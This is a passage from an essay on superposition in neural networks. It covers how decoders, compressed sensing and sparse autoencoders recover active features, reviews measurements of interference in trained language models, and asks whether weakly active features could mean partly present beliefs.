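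A threshold of 0.7 gives almost the right number of active features, partly because its errors happen to nearly cancel. It misses about three active features and includes about four absent ones. No threshold would get every feature right in a typical draw, because the highest readout among the absent features is usually around 0.76 and the lowest among the active ones is around 0.61. These figures don't show whether some other decoder could separate the two groups.

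The example also assumes that which features are active is unrelated to how the feature directions are arranged, and the calculation can be badly wrong if this assumption fails. Suppose the 100 active directions are mutually orthogonal, and an absent feature's direction points along their sum. Its cosine with each of them is only 0.1, which is within the earlier tolerance for almost orthogonal directions. But all 100 overlaps have the same sign, so they add up to a reading of 10 for the absent feature, while each active feature has a reading of exactly 1.

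Feedback can also make the calculation inaccurate. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) describes the Hopfield network, an older design that stores patterns in the connections between its neurons and recalls one from a partial or damaged copy. The other stored patterns interfere with the recall, and the simplest estimate of the variance of this interference is the number of patterns divided by the number of neurons. The interfering terms are less independent than this estimate assumes, because errors during recall feed back into the network's state and change the interference. The million-feature example avoids this problem because it reads a fixed vector once, but in a language model each layer's errors can affect later layers.

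The example shows that readouts can be graded even when the set of active features is definite. The argument from interference therefore requires a further reason to think that whether a belief is present depends on the readout rather than the coefficient.

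## Can the exact set of active features be recovered?

In the million-feature example, no threshold on the readouts picked out exactly the 100 active features. A procedure for working out the coefficients from an activation vector is called a decoder, and comparing readouts with a threshold is only one example. Shi and colleagues group decoders by the operations they may use. A linear decoder applies a fixed linear operation and may add a constant. Some decoders also apply a simple non-linear operation, such as ReLU, to each result. Others search for a short list of features that would add up to the vector. The most general class allows any rule. Whether the active features can be recovered depends on the decoder and on which combinations of features occur.

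### Two features in one dimension

In the antipodal pair, each feature is active independently with probability p and has a coefficient of 1 when active. The activation vector is the first coefficient minus the second, and the ReLU decoder fails only when both features are active.

A linear decoder does much worse. To recover the first coefficient, it would have to map 1 to 1 and both 0 and −1 to 0, which no straight line can do. When the features are rarely active, the best line gives about 0.5 if the first feature is active and about −0.5 if the second is.

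A standard way to score a decoder is the share of a coefficient's variance that it explains, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance. By this measure the best linear decoder explains exactly half, however rare the features are, because half the variation in the activation vector comes from the other feature. The ReLU decoder explains

$$1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 75 percent at p = 0.2 and 99 percent at p = 0.01, so a low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

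Even a more powerful decoder can't correct the remaining errors. The vector is 0 whether both features are active or neither is, so the decoder can only choose the likelier explanation. At p = 0.01, both features are active for about one in 9,800 zero vectors, and the decoder then counts no active features when there are two.

### Three features in a plane

In the triangle of features, the three directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. If coefficients are never negative and only one feature is active, with coefficient t, its readout is t and the other two are −t/2. ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so recovery is exact at any positive value of t.

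With two active features, the ReLU decoder makes mistakes that a better decoder avoids. If the coefficients are 1, 0.4 and 0, the readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and ReLU wrongly removes the second feature. Subtracting the lowest readout from all three and multiplying by 2/3 recovers the original coefficients. The same rule works whenever one or two features are active.

No rule can always recover the active features if all three can be active together, because equal activity in all three cancels out. Adding the same amount to every coefficient leaves the activation vector unchanged, so coefficients of 3, 2 and 1 give the same vector as 2, 1 and 0. Two combinations collide if they produce the same vector.

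Suppose the three features are "in French", "contains a question" and "mentions a dog". A question in French about a dog could produce the same activation vector as an English remark about the weather. Information is lost in this case, because a later layer that received only this vector would have to treat the two texts alike. Interference in a readout is less serious, because the vector may still contain enough information to remove it.

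A collision causes errors only if both combinations can occur. If no text activated all three features, the subtraction rule would always be exact. In the pentagon, equal activity in features 1 and 3 produces the same vector as weaker activity in feature 2 alone. A decoder that returns the shorter list will choose feature 2, which is correct only if the network added feature 2 rather than features 1 and 3.

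### The superposition catastrophe

Psychologists discussed a related problem long before language models. They use "superposition" to mean that several representations are active at once, whether or not features outnumber dimensions. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, credit Christoph von der Malsburg (1986) with the term "superposition catastrophe", which means a blend of patterns from which nobody can recover the originals. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, gives the example of a green apple and a yellow pear. If a network adds their colours and shapes together, the result is the same as for a yellow apple and a green pear.

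Here, though, the set of active features may be certain. If green, yellow, apple and pear each have their own direction, a decoder may recover all four without showing which colour goes with which fruit. This is the binding problem that arose earlier with Greg in Italy and Ana in Peru, and it would arise even if all the directions were orthogonal. The number of propositions is the same for either pairing, since each gives two coloured fruits.

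Garagnani supports the argument by observing that any vector can be written as the sum of two non-orthogonal vectors in infinitely many ways. But in two or more dimensions, any nonzero vector can also be written as the sum of two orthogonal vectors in infinitely many ways. The observation would rule out recovery only if every vector could stand for an item. If a network has a fixed list of feature directions and few are active at once, far fewer combinations could produce the same sum.

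In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues proposed a way for networks to avoid the catastrophe. They trained a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back at the next step, to hold words in short-term memory. When it had to store one word at a time, each unit came to respond to many words, but when it had to store several at once, it developed units that each responded to a single word. The University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014) illustrates the advantage with separate units for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY, which remain distinct when all three are active. These words have orthogonal directions, which removes the interference, but the network then can't represent more words than it has units.

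But networks don't always need such units. According to Garagnani, Nicolas Martin trained a similar network that produced the right output for combined patterns without developing highly selective units. Martin's thesis, *Selectivity in neural networks* (2021), reports that a greater potential for the catastrophe did not lead to more highly selective units. Bowers and colleagues also mention a 2006 model by Botvinick and Plaut that recalled lists of familiar letters using distributed codes, in which each unit helps represent many letters.

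A network can also fail on an unambiguous combination. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani, in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, trained small networks on patterns one at a time and then gave them two merged patterns. Average accuracy was 36 percent. In two of the three experiments, each pattern had its own input unit, so the merged input still identified both. The failure came from how the networks processed the input, and they had never learned to process pairs.

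### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is a set of methods for recovering a long list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries, assuming nearly all the entries are zero. Here the list contains the N coefficients, and the measurements are the n numbers in the activation vector. Because there are more unknowns than equations, infinitely many lists of coefficients fit the vector, but if only a few coefficients can be nonzero, there may be only one list that fits.

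If two different combinations of at most k active features gave the same activation vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero. With random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, the probability that any such combination exists is zero as long as 2k is no more than 4,096. So even with a million random feature directions, no two different combinations of up to 100 active features would give exactly the same activation vector, with probability 1.

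The vectors must also be far enough apart to be distinguished despite rounding and other small errors. The restricted isometry property ensures this. It requires that, for any list with at most 2k nonzero coefficients, the squared length of the activation vector be within a fraction δ of the sum of the squared coefficients. Vompa cites a result that recovery is stable if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The activation vectors of two combinations are then at least 0.76 times as far apart as their lists of coefficients.

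A decoder still has to find the right combination of features, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 from a million. A method called basis pursuit avoids testing them all. It looks for the list of coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the activation vector exactly, which a computer can find efficiently.

For example, take three features in a plane with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and an activation vector of (0.6, 0.8). The third feature alone, with a coefficient of 1, would produce this vector. So would the first two together, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. Basis pursuit selects the third feature because 1 is less than 1.4. That answer would be wrong if the network had in fact added the first two, but with enough dimensions and suitable directions such mistakes disappear. The classical theorem, as stated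 in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, is that basis pursuit can recover every combination of at most k active features exactly when the number of dimensions is of order

$$k \log \frac{N}{k}$$

Adding more possible features is therefore cheap, since N appears only inside the logarithm.

Orthogonal matching pursuit shows more directly how a decoder can do better than a threshold. It picks the feature with the largest readout, re-estimates the coefficients of all the features chosen so far, subtracts their contributions from the activation vector, and then measures the readouts again to pick the next feature. Subtracting a correctly chosen feature removes the interference it caused in the other readouts. In the million-feature example, if the first 50 choices are right, the standard deviation of the interference falls from 0.156 to about 0.11, which is typically small enough to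 separate the remaining active features from the absent ones. Vompa finds that this kind of subtraction suits language models, in which the coefficients fall steeply from the strongest feature to the weakest.

### The cost of a single linear readout

A linear readout estimates each feature's coefficient using a fixed reading direction, which may differ from the feature's own direction. It can't search or subtract one feature at a time. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng calculate how many dimensions it needs if the same reading directions must give every coefficient to within an error of ε, for every combination of at most k active features with coefficients between −1 and 1. The required number of dimensions grows nearly as k², whereas for basis pursuit it grows roughly in proportion to k.

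To show that about k² dimensions are enough, they choose feature directions whose cosines are all smaller than ε/k and read each feature along its own direction. Each of the k active features then adds less than ε/k to any other readout, so the total interference stays below ε even if every contribution has the same sign. The earlier packing argument gives the number of dimensions in which random directions can achieve this:

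$$n = \frac{4k^2 \ln N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The k² appears because the permitted cosine shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and the packing formula depends on its square.

The proof that nearly k² dimensions are necessary starts from an N-by-N table of how strongly each reading direction responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each readout has to register its own feature. The table's rank, which is its number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed n, the number of dimensions. Noga Alon proved that a table with large diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if n is too small, any sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair in which one feature adds more than ε/k to the other's readout.

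Turán's theorem, a result about networks of linked points, then implies that there are so many of these pairs that at least one readout responds this strongly to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. If those k features are active together with coefficients of 1, the total interference exceeds ε, which contradicts the original requirement. The minimum this gives is of order

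$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{N}{k}$$

Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't change the order of growth when the task is to decide which features are present. They never reverse the ranking of the readouts, so they can't separate two groups of readouts that already overlap.

This requirement is strict, because a single bad combination is enough to violate it. Vompa considers one set of active features chosen without regard to the directions, and then draws the directions at random. If there is no residual, the probability of any error of ε or more is at most η when

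$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2N}{\eta}$$

Here the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k instead of k². The two results are compatible because a set of directions can work for nearly all combinations and still fail for a few. Which result applies to a trained network depends on whether real text produces those few combinations more often than chance would.

### A million features again

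These requirements differ greatly in the example with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, 100 of them active. For the linear readouts in this table, the permitted error is 0.5, small enough for a threshold to separate coefficients of 0 and 1.

| Decoder | Combinations covered | Dimensions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | Every set of up to 100 | about 2.2 million |
| Linear readout | One given set, with a 1 percent chance of failure | about 15,300 |
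| Sparse optimisation, such as basis pursuit | Typical sets | about 1,840 |

The largest figure exceeds the one million dimensions needed to give every feature its own dimension, so the construction behind it is useless at this size. The figure of 15,300 is also higher than necessary for a typical draw. By the normal approximation, active features would typically separate from absent ones at about 5,500 dimensions, which is still more than the example has.

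k² is 10,000, more than twice the 4,096 dimensions, so a linear readout probably can't work for every set of 100 features. The theorem doesn't strictly prove this, because it leaves a constant unspecified. Its lower bound for graded coefficients applies here only if the permitted error is above 2.2, and an error that large would be meaningless for coefficients no larger than 1.

The proof of the Welch bound implies that a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, however they are arranged, have overlaps whose squares add up to at least 243 for the average feature. Even if these overlaps are spread as evenly as possible, some feature has overlaps of the same sign with 100 others that total at least 1.5 in size. If each feature is read along its own direction, activating those 100 features together when that feature is absent makes its readout wrong by at least 1.5.

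Sparse optimisation needs an estimated 2k ln(N/k) dimensions, or about 1,840, less than half of those available. The factor of 2 is a common rule of thumb for random directions, and guaranteeing recovery for every possible set requires more dimensions. The estimate also assumes that the decoder has the exact directions and that the activation vector has no residual. A trained network's directions may be less favourable than random ones, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

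### What depends on the decoder

If these assumptions hold, a sparse decoder should recover the 100 active features, each with a coefficient of 1. The earlier counts ranged from about 90 to about 27,500 because of the choice of threshold, so their spread isn't evidence that the number of active features is indeterminate.

Collisions are different because no decoder can remove them. If two permitted combinations of features produce the same vector, the vector doesn't determine which one occurred or, in some cases, how many features were active. There may still be a definite answer. In the triangle, the network added either all three features or none, but which it did depends on the earlier computation and can't be recovered from the activation vector. Residual noise creates a milder version of the problem, since a feature whose coefficient is smaller than the noise may be indistinguishable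 from an absent one.

Researchers studying a trained network have to find the feature directions as well as the active features, and they usually do both with a sparse autoencoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual design, one linear step followed by a simple non-linear operation, can't recover all sparse combinations of two or more features, even when compressed sensing can. This is because the outputs of the linear step are all combinations of the same n numbers, and the non-linear operation treats each output separately. In tests on artificial data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features, networks with more layers predicted the coefficients better.

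A better decoder would not solve the problem of unknown directions. Shi and colleagues treat finding the directions as a separate problem from reading coefficients along known ones, because accurately reconstructing the activation vectors doesn't guarantee that the directions are correct. Two sets of directions could reconstruct the same vectors equally well but give different numbers of active features.

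## How much interference is there in trained language models?

In a toy model, researchers choose the coefficients, so they can measure interference exactly by subtracting a feature's coefficient from its readout. In a trained language model, nobody knows the true coefficients or has a complete list of the features. Researchers have therefore measured how much feature directions overlap, which is the likely cause of interference, and some of its likely effects.

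### Overlap and the width of the model

A language model's last step is to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. It has one output vector per token, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the last activation vector. The scores are therefore readouts, and any overlap between the output vectors causes interference between the scores.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the overlap between tokens' output vectors in four families of openly available models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. These models have more than fifty thousand tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, and none of the output vectors had shrunk to zero. The average squared cosine between the vectors was roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of dimensions. The data were noisy,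 and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

Random directions would give the same trend, since their average squared cosine is 1/n. The best possible arrangement would too, because by the calculation behind the Welch bound, the average squared cosine of 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions can't fall below 0.92/n. The measurement therefore confirms that overlap is widespread in real models, but it doesn't show how well training has arranged the vectors.

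It is harder to show that the overlap makes predictions worse. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, the error caused by overlap was inversely proportional to the width. When they fitted the prediction errors of the four model families, the part that depended on size was proportional to the width to the power −0.91, so doubling the width removed about 47 percent of it, close to the 50 percent that the toy networks suggest. But wider models usually have more layers too, and some of the error comes from how the layers process text, so the fit is only indirect evidence of harm from interference.

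Tokens are also a rough substitute for features, since some features, such as "this text is in French", are not tokens. In the toy networks, overlaps were small for the most frequent features and larger for rare ones. If language models share this pattern, rare features have more interference than one would estimate from the average cosine.

### How well weak activations fit a feature's meaning

To study features other than tokens, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of directions called a dictionary. The strength it outputs for each feature is an estimate of that feature's coefficient. If interference affects these estimates, a feature should sometimes appear weakly active in unrelated text.

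Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2023 on a language model with a single layer. One of the 4,096 features in their dictionary responded to Arabic script, which a computer can identify from the characters alone. Arabic script made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25 percent where the feature was barely active and 98 percent where its strength was above 5. Most of the weakest activations were therefore on text in other scripts, but they still carried a good deal of information, since 25 percent is about 190 times the overall rate.

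Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. No simple program can tell whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, so they used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade roughly a thousand activations for each of four features, from 0 (irrelevant to the feature's description) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations consistently matched the description, and weaker ones matched less well. The bridge feature, for instance, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples, on the grounds that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is irrelevant to the bridge.

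Templeton and colleagues consider several explanations for the poor fit besides interference. The activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature might cover a family of related things with the bridge as its central example. The sparse autoencoder might also have failed to separate two features, or the researchers might have described the feature slightly wrongly. The last of these certainly happens. In the 2023 experiment, text that weakly activated a feature for DNA sequences often failed an automatic test for DNA. When the researchers read examples of this text, nearly all of it did involve DNA. The test had rejected some sequences because they contained spaces.

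If a weak activation reflects low confidence, the network actually added a small amount of the feature's direction, and the readout would be small even if all the directions were orthogonal. A poor fit at low strengths therefore doesn't measure interference.

### Two groups or a continuum?

If each feature were either off or fully on, and interference were slight, activation strengths would form two clear groups. Nearly all entries in a sparse autoencoder's output are exactly zero, but this alone is not evidence of two such groups, because the autoencoder's ReLU produces the zeros and its training encourages them. The nonzero strengths in the Anthropic experiments ranged from barely active to very strong, and the fit improved as strength increased, with no obvious cutoff.

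That favours a continuum, though the evidence comes mostly from a few features that the researchers chose because they were easy to check. There has been little systematic work on the question. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues write in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that no earlier study had quantitatively compared how a concept's activations are distributed in a sparse autoencoder and in the underlying model.

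As in the example with a million features, a continuum in the measured strengths doesn't show that the coefficients are graded. Suppose a feature's coefficient is always 0 or 1, and the feature is present at 0.13 percent of positions, like Arabic script. Let the interference have a standard deviation of 0.156, as in that example, and so a variance of 0.0244. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the feature is present when its readout is r are

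$$\frac{0.0013}{0.9987} \times e^{(r-0.5)/0.0244}$$

The fraction is the odds that the feature is present before seeing the readout, and the exponential is how much more likely the readout is if the feature is present than if it is absent. The probability that the feature is present is 7 percent at a readout of 0.6, 82 percent at 0.7 and more than 99 percent at 0.8. The fit improves gradually as the readout rises, even though the feature is always either present or absent. The real Arabic feature may not work this way, but its gradually improving fit is compatible with a coefficient that is either on or off.

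### Interference weights

Overlap also affects the connections between features. A virtual weight is the strength with which one feature or token directly promotes another, calculated by multiplying the network's weights along the path between them. Because these connections share a limited number of dimensions, training can't adjust each one separately. Some will be large only as a side effect of others, and these are called interference weights.

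In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) showed the effect in a small network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. The network had to reproduce its input, so the only useful connections ran from each feature to itself. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were strongly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They describe these results as very preliminary. The 2023 experiment on one-layer language models had produced a similar pattern. Two separately trained models each had a feature for Arabic script that strongly promoted Arabic characters, but the two features' weaker connections to other tokens showed little agreement.

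In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found interference weights in a trained language model by measuring their effect on its predictions. The model has one layer, 256 dimensions and 2.9 million weights. Its vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives almost 17 million direct token-to-token connections, but only about 2.1 million adjustable numbers produce them.

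The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model must predict a final "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh it. Its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential connections from "IN".

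To find out how common such connections are, Turner and colleagues wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights and estimated how much each one changed the model's output. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect lowered the model's probability for the correct next token by only about 1 percent on average, and removing 85 percent lowered it by about 7 percent. The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and the harmful ones had much smaller effects. Training seems to correct interference mainly where it would do the most harm to the model's predictions.

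In the case they examined most closely, the connections from "IN", the effects ranged in size over ten orders of magnitude without separating into influential and negligible groups. This is also a continuum, but it doesn't directly measure how strongly features are active. One also can't get a clean diagram of the network simply by discarding the small weights, because nearly half of a random sample of connections improved the predictions on average, and many of these had only slight effects.

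### What dictionaries leave unexplained

Templeton and colleagues report that the sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance of the activation vectors, leaving up to 35 percent in the residual.

A residual of this size would matter in the example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features. If those features made up 65 percent of the vector's squared length, the residual would add as much squared length as about 54 more features with coefficients of 1. Spread evenly over all dimensions, it would raise the standard deviation of the error in each readout from 0.156 to 0.19. A real residual is probably spread less evenly, so it could disturb some readouts much more than others.

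Part of the residual may consist of features that the dictionary lacks. Templeton and colleagues thought they had quite likely found only a tiny fraction of the model's features, possibly less than 1%. They also suspected that the network spreads some features over several layers. If later layers supply the rest of a feature, its activity in the middle layer may be weak because the network has computed only part of it by that point, rather than because of interference.

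The unexplained part also matters to the network's performance. In the one-layer model of 2023, the researchers replaced one component's activations with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. With 4,096 features, the reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the component's contribution to the model's predictions. With 131,072 features, it preserved 94.5 percent, so some of what the smaller autoencoder left out was not noise.

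Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the correct directions, and good scores on other tests may not either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who kept the directions in sparse autoencoders close to their random starting points. On several standard tests, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

### How the training penalty sets the count

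In each of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. Whether or not these features carry beliefs, the number active depends on a setting that the researchers chose.

A sparse autoencoder has to balance two aims, reconstructing the activation vector accurately and using little total activity. Its training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The effect is easiest to see for a feature whose direction is orthogonal to those of the other active features. If its readout is r and the autoencoder reports a strength of f, the feature contributes

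$$(r-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

to the total. This is smallest when f equals r − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. An ideal autoencoder would therefore subtract λ/2 from every readout and drop any feature whose readout was below that amount. The table shows the result for five features with readouts of 2, 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Penalty λ | Reported strengths | Features counted as active |
|---|---|---|
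| 0 | 2, 1.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.8, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

The activation vector is the same in every row, so the network has not changed. Templeton and colleagues used a penalty of 5, after rescaling the vectors so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. In a model with 10,000 dimensions, the vectors would then have a typical length of 100, and the ideal autoencoder would drop any feature with a readout below 2.5. They chose this penalty because it tended to produce interpretable features, but had little confidence it was the best choice.

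Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. The three dictionaries described the same layer of the same model, but had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Many entries in the larger two were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Without these entries, the dictionaries had about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million features.

The number of active features in a dictionary therefore can't serve as a count of beliefs, even if every feature carries a belief. Evidence for a definite number of beliefs would have to come from somewhere else. As with the earlier choice of threshold, this limitation doesn't make the number indeterminate.

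### Overlap that helps

Interference can be useful when features often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives evidence for this from networks that had to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The words themselves were the features, so the true coefficients were known.

When a network had only 200 dimensions, words with similar meanings, such as sports terms or personal names, formed clusters of overlapping directions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but returned when training also penalised large weights. Overlap among related words keeps weights small. Giving 10,000 words separate directions of length one requires squared weights that add up to about 10,000, whereas a network that uses the correlations among words needs a total equal only to its number of dimensions.

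In these networks the word "December" raised the readout of "Christmas", which often appears with it. If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" cancelled out. By contrast, the earlier *Toy Models of Superposition* found that correlated features in its toy models tended to become orthogonal, though they sometimes merged into a single feature. Merging leaves fewer features to count and no overlap between the merged ones to measure.

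Overlap of this kind makes the earlier estimate from random directions less reliable. In a passage about Christmas, several related features could all raise the readout of "December" even if the word never appeared. The networks in this experiment reproduce the clusters of related features that other researchers have found in language models, but they processed lists of words, so they don't show how much of the interference in a language model is helpful in this way.

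### Features that are not single directions

Some features need more than one direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. This can be described as one feature, the month, whose value is a position on the circle, or as twelve features, each with its own direction. The second description can make a count of the model's features badly wrong.

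Suppose the twelve months lie around a circle, 30 degrees apart, and the text is about March. The readout is 1 along the March direction, 0.87 for February and April, and 0.5 for January and May. A threshold of 0.4 would count five months as active, although the vector specifies exactly one. The neighbouring months have high readouts because the directions follow the order of the calendar, not because the network has run out of room.

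Curved arrangements like this may be common. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite plausible that networks store multidimensional features in superposition alongside one-dimensional ones. A sparse autoencoder, which adds up separate directions, may then split one curved feature across many dictionary entries.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. A neuron here is one of the numbers in a layer's activation vector. In the one-layer model of 2023, for example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is not necessarily evidence of interference.

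However, as Shi and colleagues explain, a neuron can respond to several features whose directions are exactly orthogonal. For example, two features could have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) across two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features because the directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. But the dot product of the two directions is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so neither feature interferes with the other's readout. A list of what each neuron responds to is therefore not enough to show interference, which has to be found from the directions of the features.

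### From small models to large ones

Measurements on models with up to 70 billion weights show that their output vectors overlap, which is the firmest result about large models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, also a large model, weak activations fit the features' interpretations poorly, but the detailed grading covered only four features and did not identify the cause.

The evidence that interference harms predictions is much more limited. Turner and colleagues demonstrated this harm in a model thousands of times smaller than the largest ones Liu and his co-authors examined. They also mention an earlier observation that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Anthropic's researchers suspected that these were interference weights but had no further evidence. Apart from the tiny model, all the language models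 in these measurements date from 2024 or earlier.

No one has yet measured how large interference is relative to the signal in a large language model. The figure of 0.156 comes from an idealised example, so the claim that interference makes many features in such a model look half active is an extrapolation from toy models.

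## Is a weakly active feature a partly present belief?

Even if interference in large language models were strong enough to give thousands of features middling readouts, it would take several more steps to conclude that some beliefs are only partly present. Some of these steps are reconstructions of what the argument needs, and no one has defended them in print. The full argument is as follows.

1. A network has an occurrent belief when a vehicle with the belief's content occurs in it and plays the role of a belief. Representationalists argue for this.
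2. The vehicles are feature directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that networks represent features as directions, partly because a neuron in the next layer can then pick out a feature in a single step. Extending this from features to beliefs is a reconstruction, and it could hold only for the simplest beliefs, since most propositions have no feature of their own.
3. A vehicle occurs when its feature is active. This is a reconstruction, though anyone who hopes to log a network's thoughts by listing its active features assumes something like it.
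4. Activity comes in degrees and includes interference. Experiments support this in toy models and, less securely, in trained language models.
5. No degree of activity is privileged as the point at which a feature becomes active. This too is a reconstruction.
6. It is therefore vague whether some vehicles occur, and so vague which beliefs the network has.

The closest published argument is in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. He argues that "believes" is a vague word because there is a continuum between having a belief and lacking it, with no sharp boundary. But his continuum consists of dispositions to act, feel and reason, not activation strengths.

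### From graded to vague

Words for a smoothly varying quantity aren't always vague. Bath water has a definite temperature, but "hot" is vague because no exact temperature marks the point at which water starts to be hot. "Above 40 °C" applies to the same scale and has no borderline cases. "Overdrawn" is also precise, unlike "rich", and an account one cent below zero is overdrawn just as truly as an account a thousand dollars below.

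Graded activity makes tokening vague only if "tokened" is like "hot", which has no sharp cutoff. If a feature counts as active whenever its coefficient is not zero, as in the definition of k, then "tokened" is like "overdrawn", which applies to any balance below zero. Zero is then a privileged cutoff because it separates the features that the network added to the activation vector from those it did not. A coefficient of 0.01 would be a small but complete case of tokening. Interference would create no borderline cases either, because it changes readouts, not coefficients.

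This strict definition has an awkward consequence if exact zeros are rare. Toy models have them by construction, but many language models replace ReLU with smooth functions that almost never output exactly zero. If nearly all of a million features had tiny nonzero coefficients, the network would have nearly a million occurrent beliefs at every position, most with no noticeable effect. It seems more sensible to call a feature active when its coefficient is large enough, but "large enough" is vague, like "hot", unless later layers use the feature in a way that sets a cutoff.

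So one version of the argument does lead to vagueness, but it doesn't depend on interference, since coefficients can be just as small when all the directions are orthogonal. At most, interference prevents an observer from reading the small coefficients directly, which is a measurement problem.

### Three causes of a small readout

Suppose the readout along the direction for "this text is in French" is 0.2, while text that is clearly French gives about 1. At least three situations could produce a readout of 0.2.

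The text might be in Spanish. If the Spanish direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the French one and the Spanish feature has a coefficient of 1, the French readout is 0.2 even though the French feature has a coefficient of 0.

The text might be an English menu with a few French words. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a neuron that matches its input against a template fires more strongly when the match is better. The coefficient could then measure how French the text is, and 0.2 would be the right value for a slightly French text.

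Or the text so far might be the single word "table", which is spelled the same in French and English. The coefficient could then measure the network's confidence that the text is French, and 0.2 would mean that it probably isn't.

| Cause of the readout | Coefficient | What the network represents about French | Readout if the text continues in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference from Spanish | 0 | Nothing | Stays near 0.2 |
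| A faint property | 0.2 | The text is slightly French | Stays near 0.2 |
| Low confidence | 0.2 | The text is French, with a probability of 0.2 | Moves toward 0 or 1 |

None of these cases involves a fifth of a belief. With the menu, the network fully represents that the text is slightly French, so the degree is part of the content. With the single word, the degree belongs to the network's attitude toward the content. With the Spanish text, the network has no belief about French at all.

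A better candidate for a partly present belief is one whose content the believer only half grasps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed, in which a child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before understanding what doctors are. Stalnaker thinks that at some stage the child half believes it, meaning that the child can rule out some, but not all, of the possibilities in which Daddy is not a doctor. A network might half grasp a content in the same way, if only a few of the usual inferences followed from it. But a small readout would not indicate this, because a half-understood content could be as strongly active as any other.

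### Looking active and being active

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues write that in superposition one active feature "looks like" other features slightly activating. The phrase describes the result of a dot product. Whether a feature that looks active also represents something depends on what gives a network's activity its content. Chalmers sorts most theories of content by whether they appeal to information or to use.

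On an informational theory, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. In the earlier example, a feature has a coefficient of 0 or 1 and is present at 0.13 percent of positions. With the interference assumed there, a readout of 0.2 lowers the probability that the feature is present from 0.13 percent to less than one in a hundred million, because a present feature would almost always give a much higher readout. The weak readout is therefore strong evidence that the feature is absent, and an informational theory gives no reason to treat it as a faint tokening. Where coefficients are graded, weak activity can be evidence of presence, as it was for the Arabic feature in the 2023 experiment.

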